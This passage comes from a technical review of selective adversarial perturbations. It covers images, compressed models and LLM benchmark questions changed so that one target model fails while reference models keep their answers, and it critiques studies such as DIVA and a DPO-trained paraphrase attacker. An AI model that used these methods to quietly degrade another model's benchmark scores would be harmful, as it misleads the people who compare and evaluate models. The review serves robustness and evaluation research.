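Wang and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, while protecting versions of the same models trained without adversarial examples. On ImageNet, protecting the ordinary ResNet50 lowered success against the adversarially trained one only from 99.98% to 97.09%, and the attack fooled the ordinary one on 0.02% of images. Success against DenseNet121 also changed little, but success against VGG16 fell from 97.30% to 73.04%, so Wang and colleagues' claim that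 protecting the ordinary models didn't affect the attack doesn't hold for VGG16.

They also say that maximising *L*\* guarantees that the images mislead the attacked models and hardly affect the protected ones. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a very large loss on the target can outweigh real harm to the reference. Take two candidate images, with both weights set to 1:

| Image | Target's *p* | Reference's *p* | *L*\* | Reference's *p* minus target's *p* |
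|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 7.8 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.9 | 0.90 |

Image 2 is clearly the better selective perturbation, but *L*\* is higher for image 1. Lowering the target's probability from 0.05 to 0.0001 adds 6.3 to the loss, although the target was almost certainly wrong already. In the results, this was rarely a problem, at least with three models and a generous limit. Using a difference of probabilities avoids the problem, because the target's probability can't fall below zero.

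Wang and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of adversarial examples that don't transfer, though Kwon's first friend-safe paper had appeared three years before theirs. Their paper went beyond the white-box case. It used stand-ins for protected models whose weights the attacker lacks, and a classifier to predict which models a perturbation will fool.

### DIVA and compressed models

In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) used a difference of probabilities to make two nearly identical models give different answers. Companies often compress a classifier so that it can run on a phone or camera, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. They tend to investigate problems using the original model on a server, so an image that fools only the compressed version would look harmless.

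Hao and colleagues compared an original ResNet50 with its compressed version on 30,000 photographs. Accuracy was 72.1% for the original and 70.1% for the compressed version, but on 8.1% of the photographs one was right and the other wrong. The original alone was right on 1,510 photographs, and the compressed version alone on 925.

Their attack, DIVA, maximises

*L* = *p*(original, *y*) − *c* · *p*(compressed, *y*),

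where each *p* is a model's probability for the correct label *y*, and *c* sets how much the attack on the compressed model counts. The compressed model is the target and the original is the reference. One of their examples is a photograph of a pineapple, with *c* = 1:

| | Original model's probability for "pineapple" | Compressed model's probability for "pineapple" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
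| After | 0.761 | at most 0.208 | at least 0.553 |

After the attack, the compressed model assigned a probability of 79.2% to "cairn" (a pile of stones), leaving at most 20.8% for "pineapple". The original model's confidence also fell, by almost 24 points, but it still predicted the right label. The loss function allows this trade because the 0.239 lost on the original model is smaller than the gain of at least 0.777 on the compressed model.

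For the main test, Hao and colleagues chose 3,000 photographs that all the relevant models classified correctly. They ran PGD for up to 20 steps with α = 1 and ε = 8, a limit at which people generally can't see the change. They counted an attack as a joint success if the compressed model was wrong and the original was still right. Across ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, DIVA achieved joint success on 92.3% to 97% of images, compared with 30.2% to 50.9% for an ordinary PGD attack on the compressed model.

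On ResNet50, the ordinary attack fooled the compressed model on 98.7% of images, but it also fooled the original on about 58%, leaving only 40.8% where it fooled the compressed model alone. DIVA fooled the compressed ResNet50 on 97.0% of images, so sparing the original lowered the success rate against the compressed model by 1.7 percentage points. The drop was also 1.7 points for DenseNet121, and 3.6 for MobileNet.

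The value of *c* mattered less than one might expect. Hao and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10, and joint success peaked at 10 for ResNet50, 1 for MobileNet and 0.1 for DenseNet121. They chose 1, which had the highest average. Raising it to 10 reduced the drop in success against the target to about one point or less, but average joint success also fell. Even 0.001 worked fairly well, probably because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. While the original model assigns its answer a probability near 1, small changes to the image barely affect that probability, so the compressed model's term can determine the direction of a step despite its tiny weight.

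Hao and colleagues also tested attackers who lack some of the weights. For an attacker who can extract the compressed model from a phone but has no access to the original, they trained a stand-in for the original to imitate the compressed model, then ran DIVA on that pair. Joint success on the real models was 71.1% to 96.2%. This is better evidence of selectivity than the white-box result, because the attack never saw the original model. But the compressed model was made from the original, so the result is weak evidence of how an unrelated classifier would respond. With stand-ins for both models, joint success fell to between 30.3% and 77.2%.

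DIVA also worked on models compressed by pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero. Joint success was at least 97.8%. The ordinary attack came closer to matching DIVA's success here, probably because pruning had changed the models more. The pruned and original versions disagreed on 17.1% to 33.5% of unaltered images, so an attack on one was less likely to fool the other by accident.

Robust training, a form of adversarial training, was a much greater obstacle. When Hao and colleagues compressed a robustly trained ResNet50, joint success was 10.5% for the ordinary attack and 12.8% for DIVA with *c* = 5. The best value they found was *c* = 1.5, which they report as 10.1% better than the ordinary attack. If that means percentage points, joint success was still only about 21%.

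However, the compressed model was still vulnerable, classifying only about 22% of the attacked images correctly under either attack, though it would have got some of the others wrong without an attack. Robust training seems mainly to have made the two versions fail on the same images. This fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that models were easy to separate when only one had undergone adversarial training, since both versions in DIVA's test had the same robust training.

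### Searches that accept any disagreement

*DeepXplore* had used almost the same loss as DIVA five years earlier, to find bugs. With *j* as the model it has picked at random and *c* as the class that all the models gave the original image, it maximises

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*),

where the sum covers all the other models and *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is model *k*'s probability for class *c*. With two models and no last term, this is DIVA's loss with λ₁ in place of DIVA's weight. The last term is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and it pushes the search to exercise more of the network.

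*DeepXplore* randomly picks the model whose answer it will try to change for each starting image. It doesn't need the true label, because any disagreement means that at least one model is wrong. It also restricts the kind of change instead of capping each pixel at a small amount. One rule allows it only to brighten or darken the whole image evenly, and another only to cover part of the image with a rectangle. In one case, slightly darkening a picture of a road made a self-driving model steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. To turn the method into a search for selective perturbations, an experimenter would mainly have to choose the same model *j* every time.

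Ordinary attacks can be poor at finding disagreements between models. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images of handwritten digits made two models differ. That is far below the 30.2% to 50.9% that PGD achieved in the DIVA experiments, so the rate must depend heavily on the models and the attack. The DiffGAN method needs no gradients and instead searches an image generator's inputs for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. It found about four times as many as an earlier method with the same testing budget.

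Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, wanted disagreements for another reason, which was to find out which classifiers see images most as people do. They chose two models, A and B, and two labels, such as 7 and 3, and looked for an image that A reads as a 7 and B as a 3. In its simplest form, their score is

min{*p*_A(7), *p*_B(3)}.

Maximizing the minimum of the two probabilities, rather than their sum, prevents a search from offsetting a low probability on one model with a high one on the other. If model A gives 7 a probability of 0.99 and model B gives 3 only 0.30, the sum is 1.29 and the minimum is 0.30. If both probabilities are 0.60, the sum falls to 1.20 but the minimum rises to 0.60. A plain minimum depends only on the smaller probability, so for the gradient steps Golan and colleagues used a smooth version that depends on both.

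They started from random noise, so there was no original answer to flip or true label to preserve, and they set no limit on how far the image could change. People judged the finished images instead. In the experiment on handwritten digits, 30 people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. Pairs of standard classifiers often assigned different digits, with high confidence, to images that looked meaningless to people. The model that best predicted the human ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, not just how to tell the digits apart. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) applied the method to pairs of faces, choosing sets on which six models disagreed about how different the faces were.

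To find selective perturbations, an experimenter could also use a minimum, maximising whichever is smaller, the reference's probability for the right answer or the target's probability for a wrong one. This would address the weakness in *L*\*, because image 1 in the earlier example could score no more than 0.20.

### A method that spares one model

*Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a more recent image method, needs no joint loss and no access to the models it disrupts. It adds noise that does not affect one authorised model, so that only this model can use the image. Suppose the authorised model's first layer adds two pixel values together. Raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 leaves the sum unchanged. If another model's first layer subtracts one value from the other, its result changes by 10. Real first layers have many combinations of pixel changes that leave their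 output unchanged, and the method finds them from the authorised model's weights alone.

With ResNet-50 as the authorised model, its accuracy on ImageNet went from 80.3% to 80.2%, while four other classifiers fell to 0.1% or below. The method also worked on models that answer questions about pictures. The authorised model, InternVL3-1B, went from 72.7% to 72.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 78.8% to 18.3%. All the harmed models were unseen, but the changes to the images are large. At the strength used for the ImageNet figures, pixels typically change by about a tenth of the full range, and the method deliberately makes images hard for people to read. It also does the reverse of what this report covers, since it spares one model and harms all the rest.

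### Why the steps do not carry over to text

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, for example from 120 to 121. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a small step along the gradient almost always leads to a point that isn't any token's embedding. Moving from there to the nearest token may undo the step, or may go so far that the gradient, which describes only small changes, no longer predicts the effect. The limit ε also has no good equivalent for text, because words with opposite meanings, such as "most" and "least", can have similar embeddings.

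*DeepXplore* handled integer inputs by rounding the gradient to an integer. That makes sense for a count, but a token's number in the vocabulary is only a label, so token 501 needn't resemble token 502.

Attacks on language models therefore tend to use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), for example, uses it to estimate roughly how much each possible replacement would help. It then runs the model on the most promising replacements at each position and keeps the one that works best.

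Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, combined GCG with a joint loss. They wanted to tell whether one language model had been made from another. They asked a model to choose an item at random, such as a letter from a to z, and searched for a prefix that made it favour a particular one. A prefix like "output letter c" would work on almost any model and so reveal nothing. To avoid this, they took candidates from the first model's gradient and kept the one with the largest value of

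*p*(first model) − *p*(unrelated model),

where each *p* is the probability of the chosen letter. This is the same kind of difference as in DIVA. When they had only probabilities and no gradients, they replaced words at random and used the same score.

The prefixes also worked on models derived from the first one. The probability of getting so many matches by chance was about 10⁻²³⁹ for a version of Llama-3-8B trained further on school mathematics problems, and about 1 in 7,000 for a version trained on general instructions. The prefixes had no such effect on unrelated models. A joint loss can therefore find text that influences one family of models and leaves others unaffected. But Chen and colleagues allowed any string of tokens as a prefix, and they requested a random letter, so there was no correct answer to override. Changing a model's answer to a benchmark question is much harder, because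 the edit has to keep the question's meaning and override what the model has learned.

Other work on recognising language models has similar aims but doesn't always include other models in the loss. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method called TRAP that finds a suffix that makes one model give a preset answer while others give different or incoherent answers. *SRAF* (2025) optimises a prompt on several related models at once and expects it to have no effect on unrelated models, but its loss has no term for them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) looks for prompts where a model gives one token only a slightly higher probability than another, because other models are then likely to answer differently.

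A search for edits to benchmark questions can use a joint loss even without gradients. BAE would only need to rank its candidates by the reference models' probabilities minus the target's, as in the example of the two partial edits. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) used a similar approach with images. It changed one random pixel at a time and kept the change if it improved a score that rewarded disagreement between two models and penalised distance from the original image. This found an image that separated the two models in 99.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% and 76.9% for two attacks adapted from the single-model setting.

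Using a joint score requires extra queries because the reference models have to answer every candidate. The search would still need the reference check at the end, since a high joint score doesn't ensure that every reference model's answer is unchanged.

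## Training a model to write selective edits

BAE and DeepWordBug change words or characters one at a time, so neither could turn the MMLU item "Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by" into "How can large triplet repeat expansions be identified?" A search can list 50 fillers for a blank, but there are too many ways to rewrite a whole sentence to list them all. Dubrovsky and colleagues therefore had a language model write paraphrases, scored them by how the other models answered, and trained that model to produce more like the highest-scoring ones.

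### One round of training

Each round has five steps:

1. The writer produces five paraphrases of every question. Its instructions are to keep the meaning, change the wording naturally and not answer the question.
2. Filters for meaning and grammar, like those in the word-level search, remove unsuitable paraphrases.
3. The target and two reference models answer each remaining paraphrase, and a cost function turns their answers into one number.
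4. The paraphrase with the lowest cost becomes the "best" and the one with the highest cost the "worst".
5. Training moves the writer towards the best paraphrases, and the next round starts with new ones.

The scoring uses only the letter that each model chooses, so an attacker could use the method with black-box access to the target and would need weights only for the writer. With five paraphrases and three models, each round takes 15 answers per question, compared with 235 queries for the word search with the lowest query count given earlier. Training took eight minutes per round on one H100 graphics processor.

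According to the paper's appendix, though, the writer and the target were the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the attacker has to use a different model as the writer.

### Scoring two paraphrases

The cost of a paraphrase is

*C* = 0.5 · *L*(target) + 0.5 · *L*(others).

The first term is lowest when the target answers wrongly, and the second is lowest when no reference model changes its answer. The simplest way to put numbers on this is to set *L*(target) to 1 if the target is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *L*(others) to the share of references that changed their answers. Here are two invented paraphrases of the planet question, to which all three models originally gave the correct answer, B:

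| Paraphrase | W (target) | X (reference) | Y (reference) | *L*(target) | *L*(others) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet completes an orbit of the Sun most quickly? | A | A | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Which of these planets has the shortest year? | B | B | B | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first paraphrase scores best even though it flips X as well as W and so isn't selective. The reference check in the word search would have rejected it. A paraphrase that flipped only W would score 0, where lower is better, and one that flipped all three models would score 0.50, the same as one that flipped none. If none of the five paraphrases is selective, the writer may therefore learn from an edit that also changes a reference model's answer.

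When no paraphrase met the strict conditions, Dubrovsky and colleagues chose as the final edit the one that damaged the target model most within the other constraints. Some of the final edits may therefore harm a reference model as well.

### Learning from the best, or from the best and the worst

Dubrovsky and colleagues compared two ways of training the writer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the best paraphrases, and raises the probability that the writer will produce them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs, and trains the writer to favour the best paraphrase over the worst. For each pair, DPO minimises

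−log σ(β · [log(*p*(best) / *p*₀(best)) − log(*p*(worst) / *p*₀(worst))]),

where *p* is the writer's current probability of producing a paraphrase, *p*₀ is its probability before training, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dubrovsky and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, *p* equals *p*₀ and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the best paraphrase ten times as likely and the worst a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The low β means that the writer has to change its habits a lot before the loss levels off.

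Independent evidence suggests that training on preference pairs (DPO) works better than fine-tuning on examples for this sort of task. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested whether a Llama 3 model could make a particular kind of change, such as altering how clauses nest. The model succeeded 14% of the time without extra training, 11% after fine-tuning on examples, and 34% after DPO.

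But the writer can learn from a pair only if its two members differ, and Dubrovsky and colleagues' samples are often identical. Four of their five paraphrases of the triplet-repeat item are the same. Their five paraphrases of an algebra question include only two distinct sentences, so they can have at most two different costs. If those costs are equal, the labels "best" and "worst" are arbitrary.

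Training a rewriter can reduce the variety of its edits. *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a rewriter to make another model fail at choosing and filling in software functions, and reports that such rewriters tend to settle on similar patterns for different queries. To counter this, it collects every failure found during training, including the early ones, and stops once the reward levels off. Another option is to plan the variety in advance. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) presents MASTER, which rewrites a question over several rounds to mislead a target model and sorts the successful rewrites into named principles. MASTER has also misled models on MMLU items without changing the answer options.

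### How far the target's accuracy fell

Before training, the writer's paraphrases lowered accuracy by 0.06 for the target, 0.04 for Mistral-7B and 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the selectivity gap was only 0.01. SFT had raised the target's drop to just 0.07 by its third round. DPO raised it to 0.08, 0.09 and then 0.10.

By the second round of DPO, the reference models had also recovered slightly. Mistral-7B's drop had shrunk to 0.01 and Llama-3.1-8B's to 0.04, which gives a gap of 0.05. Training therefore made the paraphrases more selective, but only modestly. The target's drop grew by 0.04 between untrained sampling and the last round of DPO, or about 11 questions out of 285, and the results include no estimate of how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

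Dubrovsky and colleagues write that the other models moved by at most 0.02, but their own table shows Llama-3.1-8B down by 0.04 both after the third round of SFT and after the second round of DPO. The statement might be true of changes from one training round to the next, but those changes don't determine selectivity. The final result also doesn't clearly meet their threshold, which requires a gap of more than 0.10. The target's accuracy dropped by 0.10, so the gap could exceed that only if both reference models had gained accuracy.

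It's also unclear which model they attacked in the paraphrase experiments. They name Qwen2-7B in the discussion of the word-level results, Qwen2.5-7B in the tables of results, and Qwen3-8B-Instruct in the appendix. The target's starting accuracy was 0.81, while Qwen2-7B had scored 0.74 in the word-level experiments. The paraphrase experiments used a different set-up, which scored whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable, but this can't easily explain the difference because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored lower than before. The target was probably one of the two newer models, but the scores don't show which.

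### Training and testing on the same questions

The model that writes the edits probably trained on the questions used to score it. The appendix lists the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and many other settings, but no split between training and test questions. The method also feeds each round's newly scored paraphrases back into training.

This doesn't matter to someone who wants to lower one model's score on a fixed, public set of questions, because the training is just another way to search for edits to those questions. It matters a good deal for the claim that the writer learned something general about the target's weaknesses. To check that claim, Dubrovsky and colleagues would have to give the trained writer new questions and test the first paraphrases it produced.

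A related experiment gives some idea of how much might be lost on new questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examines 17 prompts that an optimiser had edited to raise a model's accuracy. The average gain was 7.9 percentage points on the questions that had guided the editing and 5.2 on new ones, about a third less. For the ten prompts written for MMLU subjects, though, the gain was small on both sets, at 2.9 points on the original questions and 2.6 on the new ones.

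The comparison with untrained sampling also may not control for the number of attempts. By the end of the third round, the DPO method could have tried 20 paraphrases of each question, five before training and five after each round. Some of the target's extra drop may come from those additional attempts. A fairer baseline would let the untrained writer produce 20 paraphrases and keep the best. It is also unclear whether the sampling figure reflects the best of five, because all three models lost nearly the same amount. That looks more like the ordinary effect of rewording a question than the result of choosing paraphrases that hurt one model.

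### Raising one model's score

Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained the writer to raise the target's accuracy while leaving the references' accuracy unchanged. This failed with the weights at 0.5 each. DPO raised the target's accuracy only when they increased the target's weight to 0.95, which left 0.05 for the references. The target's accuracy then rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Llama-3.1-8B was down by 0.21 after the second round and finished at 0.48, compared with 0.64 at the start. Mistral-7B finished about 0.03 higher than it started.

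This isn't selective improvement, because one reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost three times as much as the target gained. The selectivity gap for improvement leaves out that loss because it compares only gains (0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02).

The need for such a high weight is odd. If the costs are all-or-nothing, as in the planet example, any weight above 0.5 ranks every paraphrase that the target answers correctly ahead of every one that it doesn't, and the references only break ties. A weight of 0.95 would then give exactly the same ranking as 0.6, and moving from 0.5 to 0.95 would change almost nothing. Dubrovsky and colleagues may have used graded costs, based on probabilities, in which case a large improvement in a reference's stability could outweigh a small gain for the target. Or they may not have tried weights between 0.5 and 0.95.

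At 0.95, the method is close to ordinary query rewriting, in which only one model's accuracy counts. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) trains a rewriter this way for questions in many languages. The rewriter's reward is the accuracy of a fixed model on the rewritten questions, regardless of how the wording affects other models.

### Why helping one model alone seems harder

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A target that is right on 81% of questions gives an attacker many more chances to do harm than good. Any of three wrong options will do for harm, but only one option will do for help. Suppose an edit merely unsettles the model, so that on a fraction *f* of questions, right or wrong, it switches to another option at random. Accuracy then changes by

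*f* · (0.19 × ⅓ − 0.81) = −0.75*f*.

If *f* is 0.08, accuracy falls by 0.06, the same as the target's drop with untrained sampling. Real models don't switch answers at random, but *The Wording Effect* (2026) also reports a net loss. Across eight models and three benchmarks, rephrasing made correct answers wrong more often than it made wrong answers correct. Edits meant to raise the target's accuracy have to offset this general loss before they produce a gain.

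However, the edits meant to help the target model did rather well relative to the room for improvement. They raised its accuracy by 0.05, about a quarter of the 0.19 it had got wrong, while the edits meant to hurt it lowered its accuracy by 0.10, only about an eighth of the 0.81 it had got right. The main difficulty was doing this without changing the reference models' answers.

Work on image classifiers also suggests that it isn't especially hard to alter an input so that a model answers correctly. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* calls images altered this way "hypocritical". It uses PGD to move each image towards the correct label, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 levels. These changes raised one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 100%. They raised another classifier's accuracy from 9.8% to 100%, even though 90% of the labels in its training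 data were noisy, so a nearly useless model could have passed an inspection that used such images.

Adversarial training made these changes harder to find, and gives a better comparison between help and harm, because neither succeeded every time:

| Images | Original accuracy | After harmful changes | After helpful changes | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
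| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 52.0% | 96.9% | 38% | 81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.2% | 22.0% | 72.0% | 53% | 47% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of wrong answers that edits could correct was much larger than the share of right answers they could spoil. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the two shares were similar. Moving a misclassified image to its correct label was also easier than moving it to a particular wrong one, which makes sense if the classifier has already picked up some evidence for the right answer.

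These experiments helped one model at a time and left the effect on other models for future work. Controlling that effect may be the difficult part, because an edit that makes a question clearer should help many models, whereas one that exploits a model's quirk may help only that model. Dubrovsky and colleagues' cost function counts a reference model as disturbed even when its answer goes from wrong to right, so it would penalise clearer wording.

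Studies of prompt optimisation, which looks for instructions that raise a model's accuracy, give this idea mixed support. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts optimised on three other models all outperformed, by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points on Qwen3.5-4B, a prompt that a rival method had optimised on Qwen3.5-4B itself. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, though by less, but in a few cases they did harm. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) also finds that the benefit depends on the model receiving the prompt, although one prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%.

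*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that an improvement can be specific to one model, at least when it comes from an instruction. Four optimised prompts had improved a model's accuracy on the group of examples it found hardest. None of the gains held on two other models of similar accuracy, and some became significant losses. In a separate test on classifying online comments, the effects of 25 prompts on two models had a correlation of only 0.28, although measurement noise was very low.

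Llama-3.1-8B's large loss also fits better with paraphrases that suited the target but had drifted away from what the other models handle well. If the helpful paraphrases were simply clearer, they should have helped Llama-3.1-8B too. Selective improvement may be easier with a different search method, since *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* reports the same broad pattern for improvement as for harm in a smaller experiment.

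### Predicting which models an image will fool

Wang and colleagues' joint loss needed gradients from every model, but they also devised a method for attackers who can only query the target and reference models. Like Dubrovsky and colleagues' paraphrase method, it learns from edits the attacker has already tried, but it trains a classifier to predict an edit's effects rather than a model to write edits.

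The attacker uses a third image model, whose weights they have, to make many adversarial images. They run the target and the reference on each image and sort the perturbations into four groups: those that fool both models, only the target, only the reference, or neither. They then train a small neural network to predict the group from the perturbation alone.

Wang and colleagues reached 75% to 79% accuracy on test data with one classifier for all labels, and 91% to 92% with a separate classifier for each label. With equal numbers in each group, guessing would be right 25% of the time. So a perturbation reveals a good deal about which models it will fool.

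To attack a new image, they make an ordinary perturbation with the third model and run it through the classifier. If the classifier predicts "only the target", they keep the perturbation. Otherwise they use the classifier's gradients to find a second, smaller perturbation that changes the prediction to "only the target", and add it to the first. They can then check the result on the real models and start again if it fails.

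They tested this with DenseNet121 as the target, VGG16 as the reference and ResNet50 as the third model. These are average success rates over ten labels from each dataset, where "before" means an ordinary attack on ResNet50:

| Dataset | Target fooled, before | Target fooled, after | Reference fooled, before | Reference fooled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 53% | 79% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 55% | 51% | 55% | 20% |

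The ordinary attack fooled the two models about equally often. With the classifier, it fooled the target far more often than the reference, but its success rate against the target on CIFAR-10 fell by about a third. The joint loss, with full access to both models, had fooled the same target on 98.5% of CIFAR-10 images and the same reference on 2.5%.

An attacker who has the target's weights can do better by training a stand-in for the reference. On ImageNet, using a stand-in with the reference's architecture, the joint loss fooled the target on 99.7% of images and the reference on 27%. The classifier fooled the reference somewhat less often than the joint loss did, but it fooled the target only about half as often.

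The classifier method also becomes unwieldy with more models. Each additional model doubles the number of groups, so one target and four references would need 32 groups, each with enough examples to train on. The paraphrase method avoids this by combining all the references' answers into a single loss.

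## Testing on models left out of the search

As the planet example showed, a reference model's unchanged answer is weak evidence that an edit is specific to the target, W. The edit could change most other models' answers but happen not to change the references' answers.

A calculation shows how much the references' results can mislead. Suppose half of the edits that change W's answer are generic and change any other model's answer 60% of the time. The other half exploit something particular to W and change any other model's answer only 2% of the time. The search accepts an edit if it changes W's answer and none of the references' answers.

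| Number of references | Accepted edits that are generic | Flips on each reference | Flips on an unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 31% |
| 2 | 14% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 1% | 0% | 3% |

Suppose half the candidate edits are generic, each changing any other model's answer with probability 60%, and half are specific, doing so with probability 2%, independently for each model. If the search accepts only edits that leave two reference models' answers unchanged, a generic edit passes with probability 0.4² = 0.16 and a specific one with probability 0.98² = 0.96, so 14% of the accepted edits are generic. An unseen model's answer then changes on 0.14 × 60% + 0.86 × 2% = 10% of the accepted edits.

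The references flip on 0% of the accepted edits whatever the mix. This would be true even if W had no weaknesses of its own and every edit were generic, in which case an unseen model would flip on 60% of the accepted edits. In this example the check cuts unseen models' flips from 31% to 10%, but an experimenter who tested only the references couldn't know that.

### The order of the test

A test on unseen models has five steps:

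1. Split the models. The experimenter chooses the target, the references and the unseen models before searching.
2. Search for edits, querying only the target and the references.
3. Freeze the edits. The experimenter saves the exact wording of every item, the prompt and the scoring method, and restores the original wording wherever the search failed.
4. Run the unseen models on the original and edited items, with the same settings for both.
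5. Report each unseen model separately, with its starting accuracy, accuracy drop and flips.

Freezing the edits is the easiest step to get wrong. If the experimenter runs an unseen model, sees that it lost 0.15 and removes the worst edits, that model has in effect become a reference. The same happens if they try three search methods and keep the one that did the least harm to the unseen models. In either case, they would need new unseen models to test the resulting edits.

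*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes an unusually strict version of this step, testing whether a score based on a Qwen model's internal layers could predict which rewrites of a question would make the model fail. The test used 241 MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly and that had not been used to fit the score. The score, the prompt format and the model's settings were fixed in advance, and the search scored 25,691 rewrites without using the model's answers to them. The score picked out rewrites that were more likely to cause failures, but the search found no new type of rewrite that worked across questions.

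A search for selective edits has to use the answers of the target and the references, so it can't be as blind as that experiment, but it can leave out the unseen models' answers. The experiment also set aside two low-risk rewrites of each question as controls. A test of selectivity could do the same, using ordinary rewordings that nobody had chosen for their effect on the target.

Controls matter because rewording a question tends to hurt performance somewhat even when the changes don't target a particular model. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that word-level changes significantly lowered accuracy for nearly all the models and tasks tested, while changes to sentence structure had mixed effects and occasionally helped. If an unseen model loses 0.05 on both the selective edits and the controls, its loss is probably just the usual effect of changing words. If it loses 0.05 only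 on the selective edits, they probably exploit a weakness that it shares with the target.

Reporting each model separately shows when the edits badly affect one model, which an average can hide. If five unseen models lose 0.02 each and a sixth loses 0.20, the average loss is only 0.05. The number of flipped answers is also needed, because newly correct answers can cancel out newly wrong ones in a single model's accuracy. In *perturber* (2026), the "confusable words" perturbation had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

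### Which models to leave out

The choice of unseen models determines what the test can show. Suppose Gemma-3-12B is the target and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B are the references. Three possible unseen models would each test something different:

| Unseen model | Relation to the others | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Smaller sibling of the target | The edits exploit a weakness of the Gemma family |
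| Qwen2-1.5B | Smaller sibling of a reference | Protecting a model does little for its relatives |
| Mistral-7B | From a different developer | The edits confuse models in general |

A small drop on Qwen2-1.5B would be weak evidence of selectivity, because the search had already favored edits that left a closely related model's answers unchanged. A small drop on Mistral-7B would be better evidence. If every unseen model were closely related to a reference model, the edits would look more selective than they are.

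Dubrovsky and colleagues ran their attacks within model families as well as between them. These are the accuracy drops for BAE, where a negative number again means a gain:

| Target | Other models | Target, no check | Others, no check | Target, with check | Others, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 3B, 1B | 0.17 | 0.08, 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.01, 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1B | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
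| Qwen2-7B | 1.5B | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

Without the check, the other models count as unseen. The smaller Llama models lost 0.03 to 0.08, no more than the 0.05 to 0.09 that unrelated models lost under BAE in the main experiment. On these figures, models from the target's family were no more likely than unrelated models to share its failures.

Size complicates the comparison, though, because the smaller model started closer to chance. Guessing would score about 0.25. The 1B model started at 0.45, about 0.20 above guessing, and the 11B model started at 0.69, about 0.44 above. A drop of 0.05 is therefore about a quarter of the 1B model's margin over guessing but only about a ninth of the 11B model's. Unseen models should have roughly the same starting accuracy as the target, or the experimenter should report each drop as a fraction of that model's margin.

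The check weakened the attack much more within the Llama family than it had between families. It cut the target's drop from 0.17 to 0.10 for the 11B model and from 0.17 to 0.11 for the 3B model, whereas Mistral-7B had lost about the same with and without it. Models in the same family may share more weaknesses, so more of the edits that change one model's answer also change the other's. But the check also required the 1B model to answer every edited question correctly, and that model got 55% of the original questions wrong. This alone could have ruled out many edits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from the effect of a weak reference model.

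The Qwen result without the check looks like a mistake. BAE reduced Qwen2-7B's accuracy by 0.22 in the main experiment, but by only 0.05 here. The figures for BAE and DeepWordBug are identical to those for Qwen2-7B when Llama-3.1-8B was the target, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

Shared training data matters too, and is harder to spot than a shared name. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum found that image classifiers trained separately on the same dataset were more likely to share weaknesses. With language models, one developer may also train a model on the output of another developer's. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked several chat models what they were. OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was OpenAI's GPT-4, and a version of Mixtral answered that it was OpenAI's InstructGPT. Gubri and colleagues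 think such models picked up these identities from training on other models' answers. An experimenter should therefore check what models from different companies were trained on before calling them unrelated.

### The 2026 experiment on MMLU

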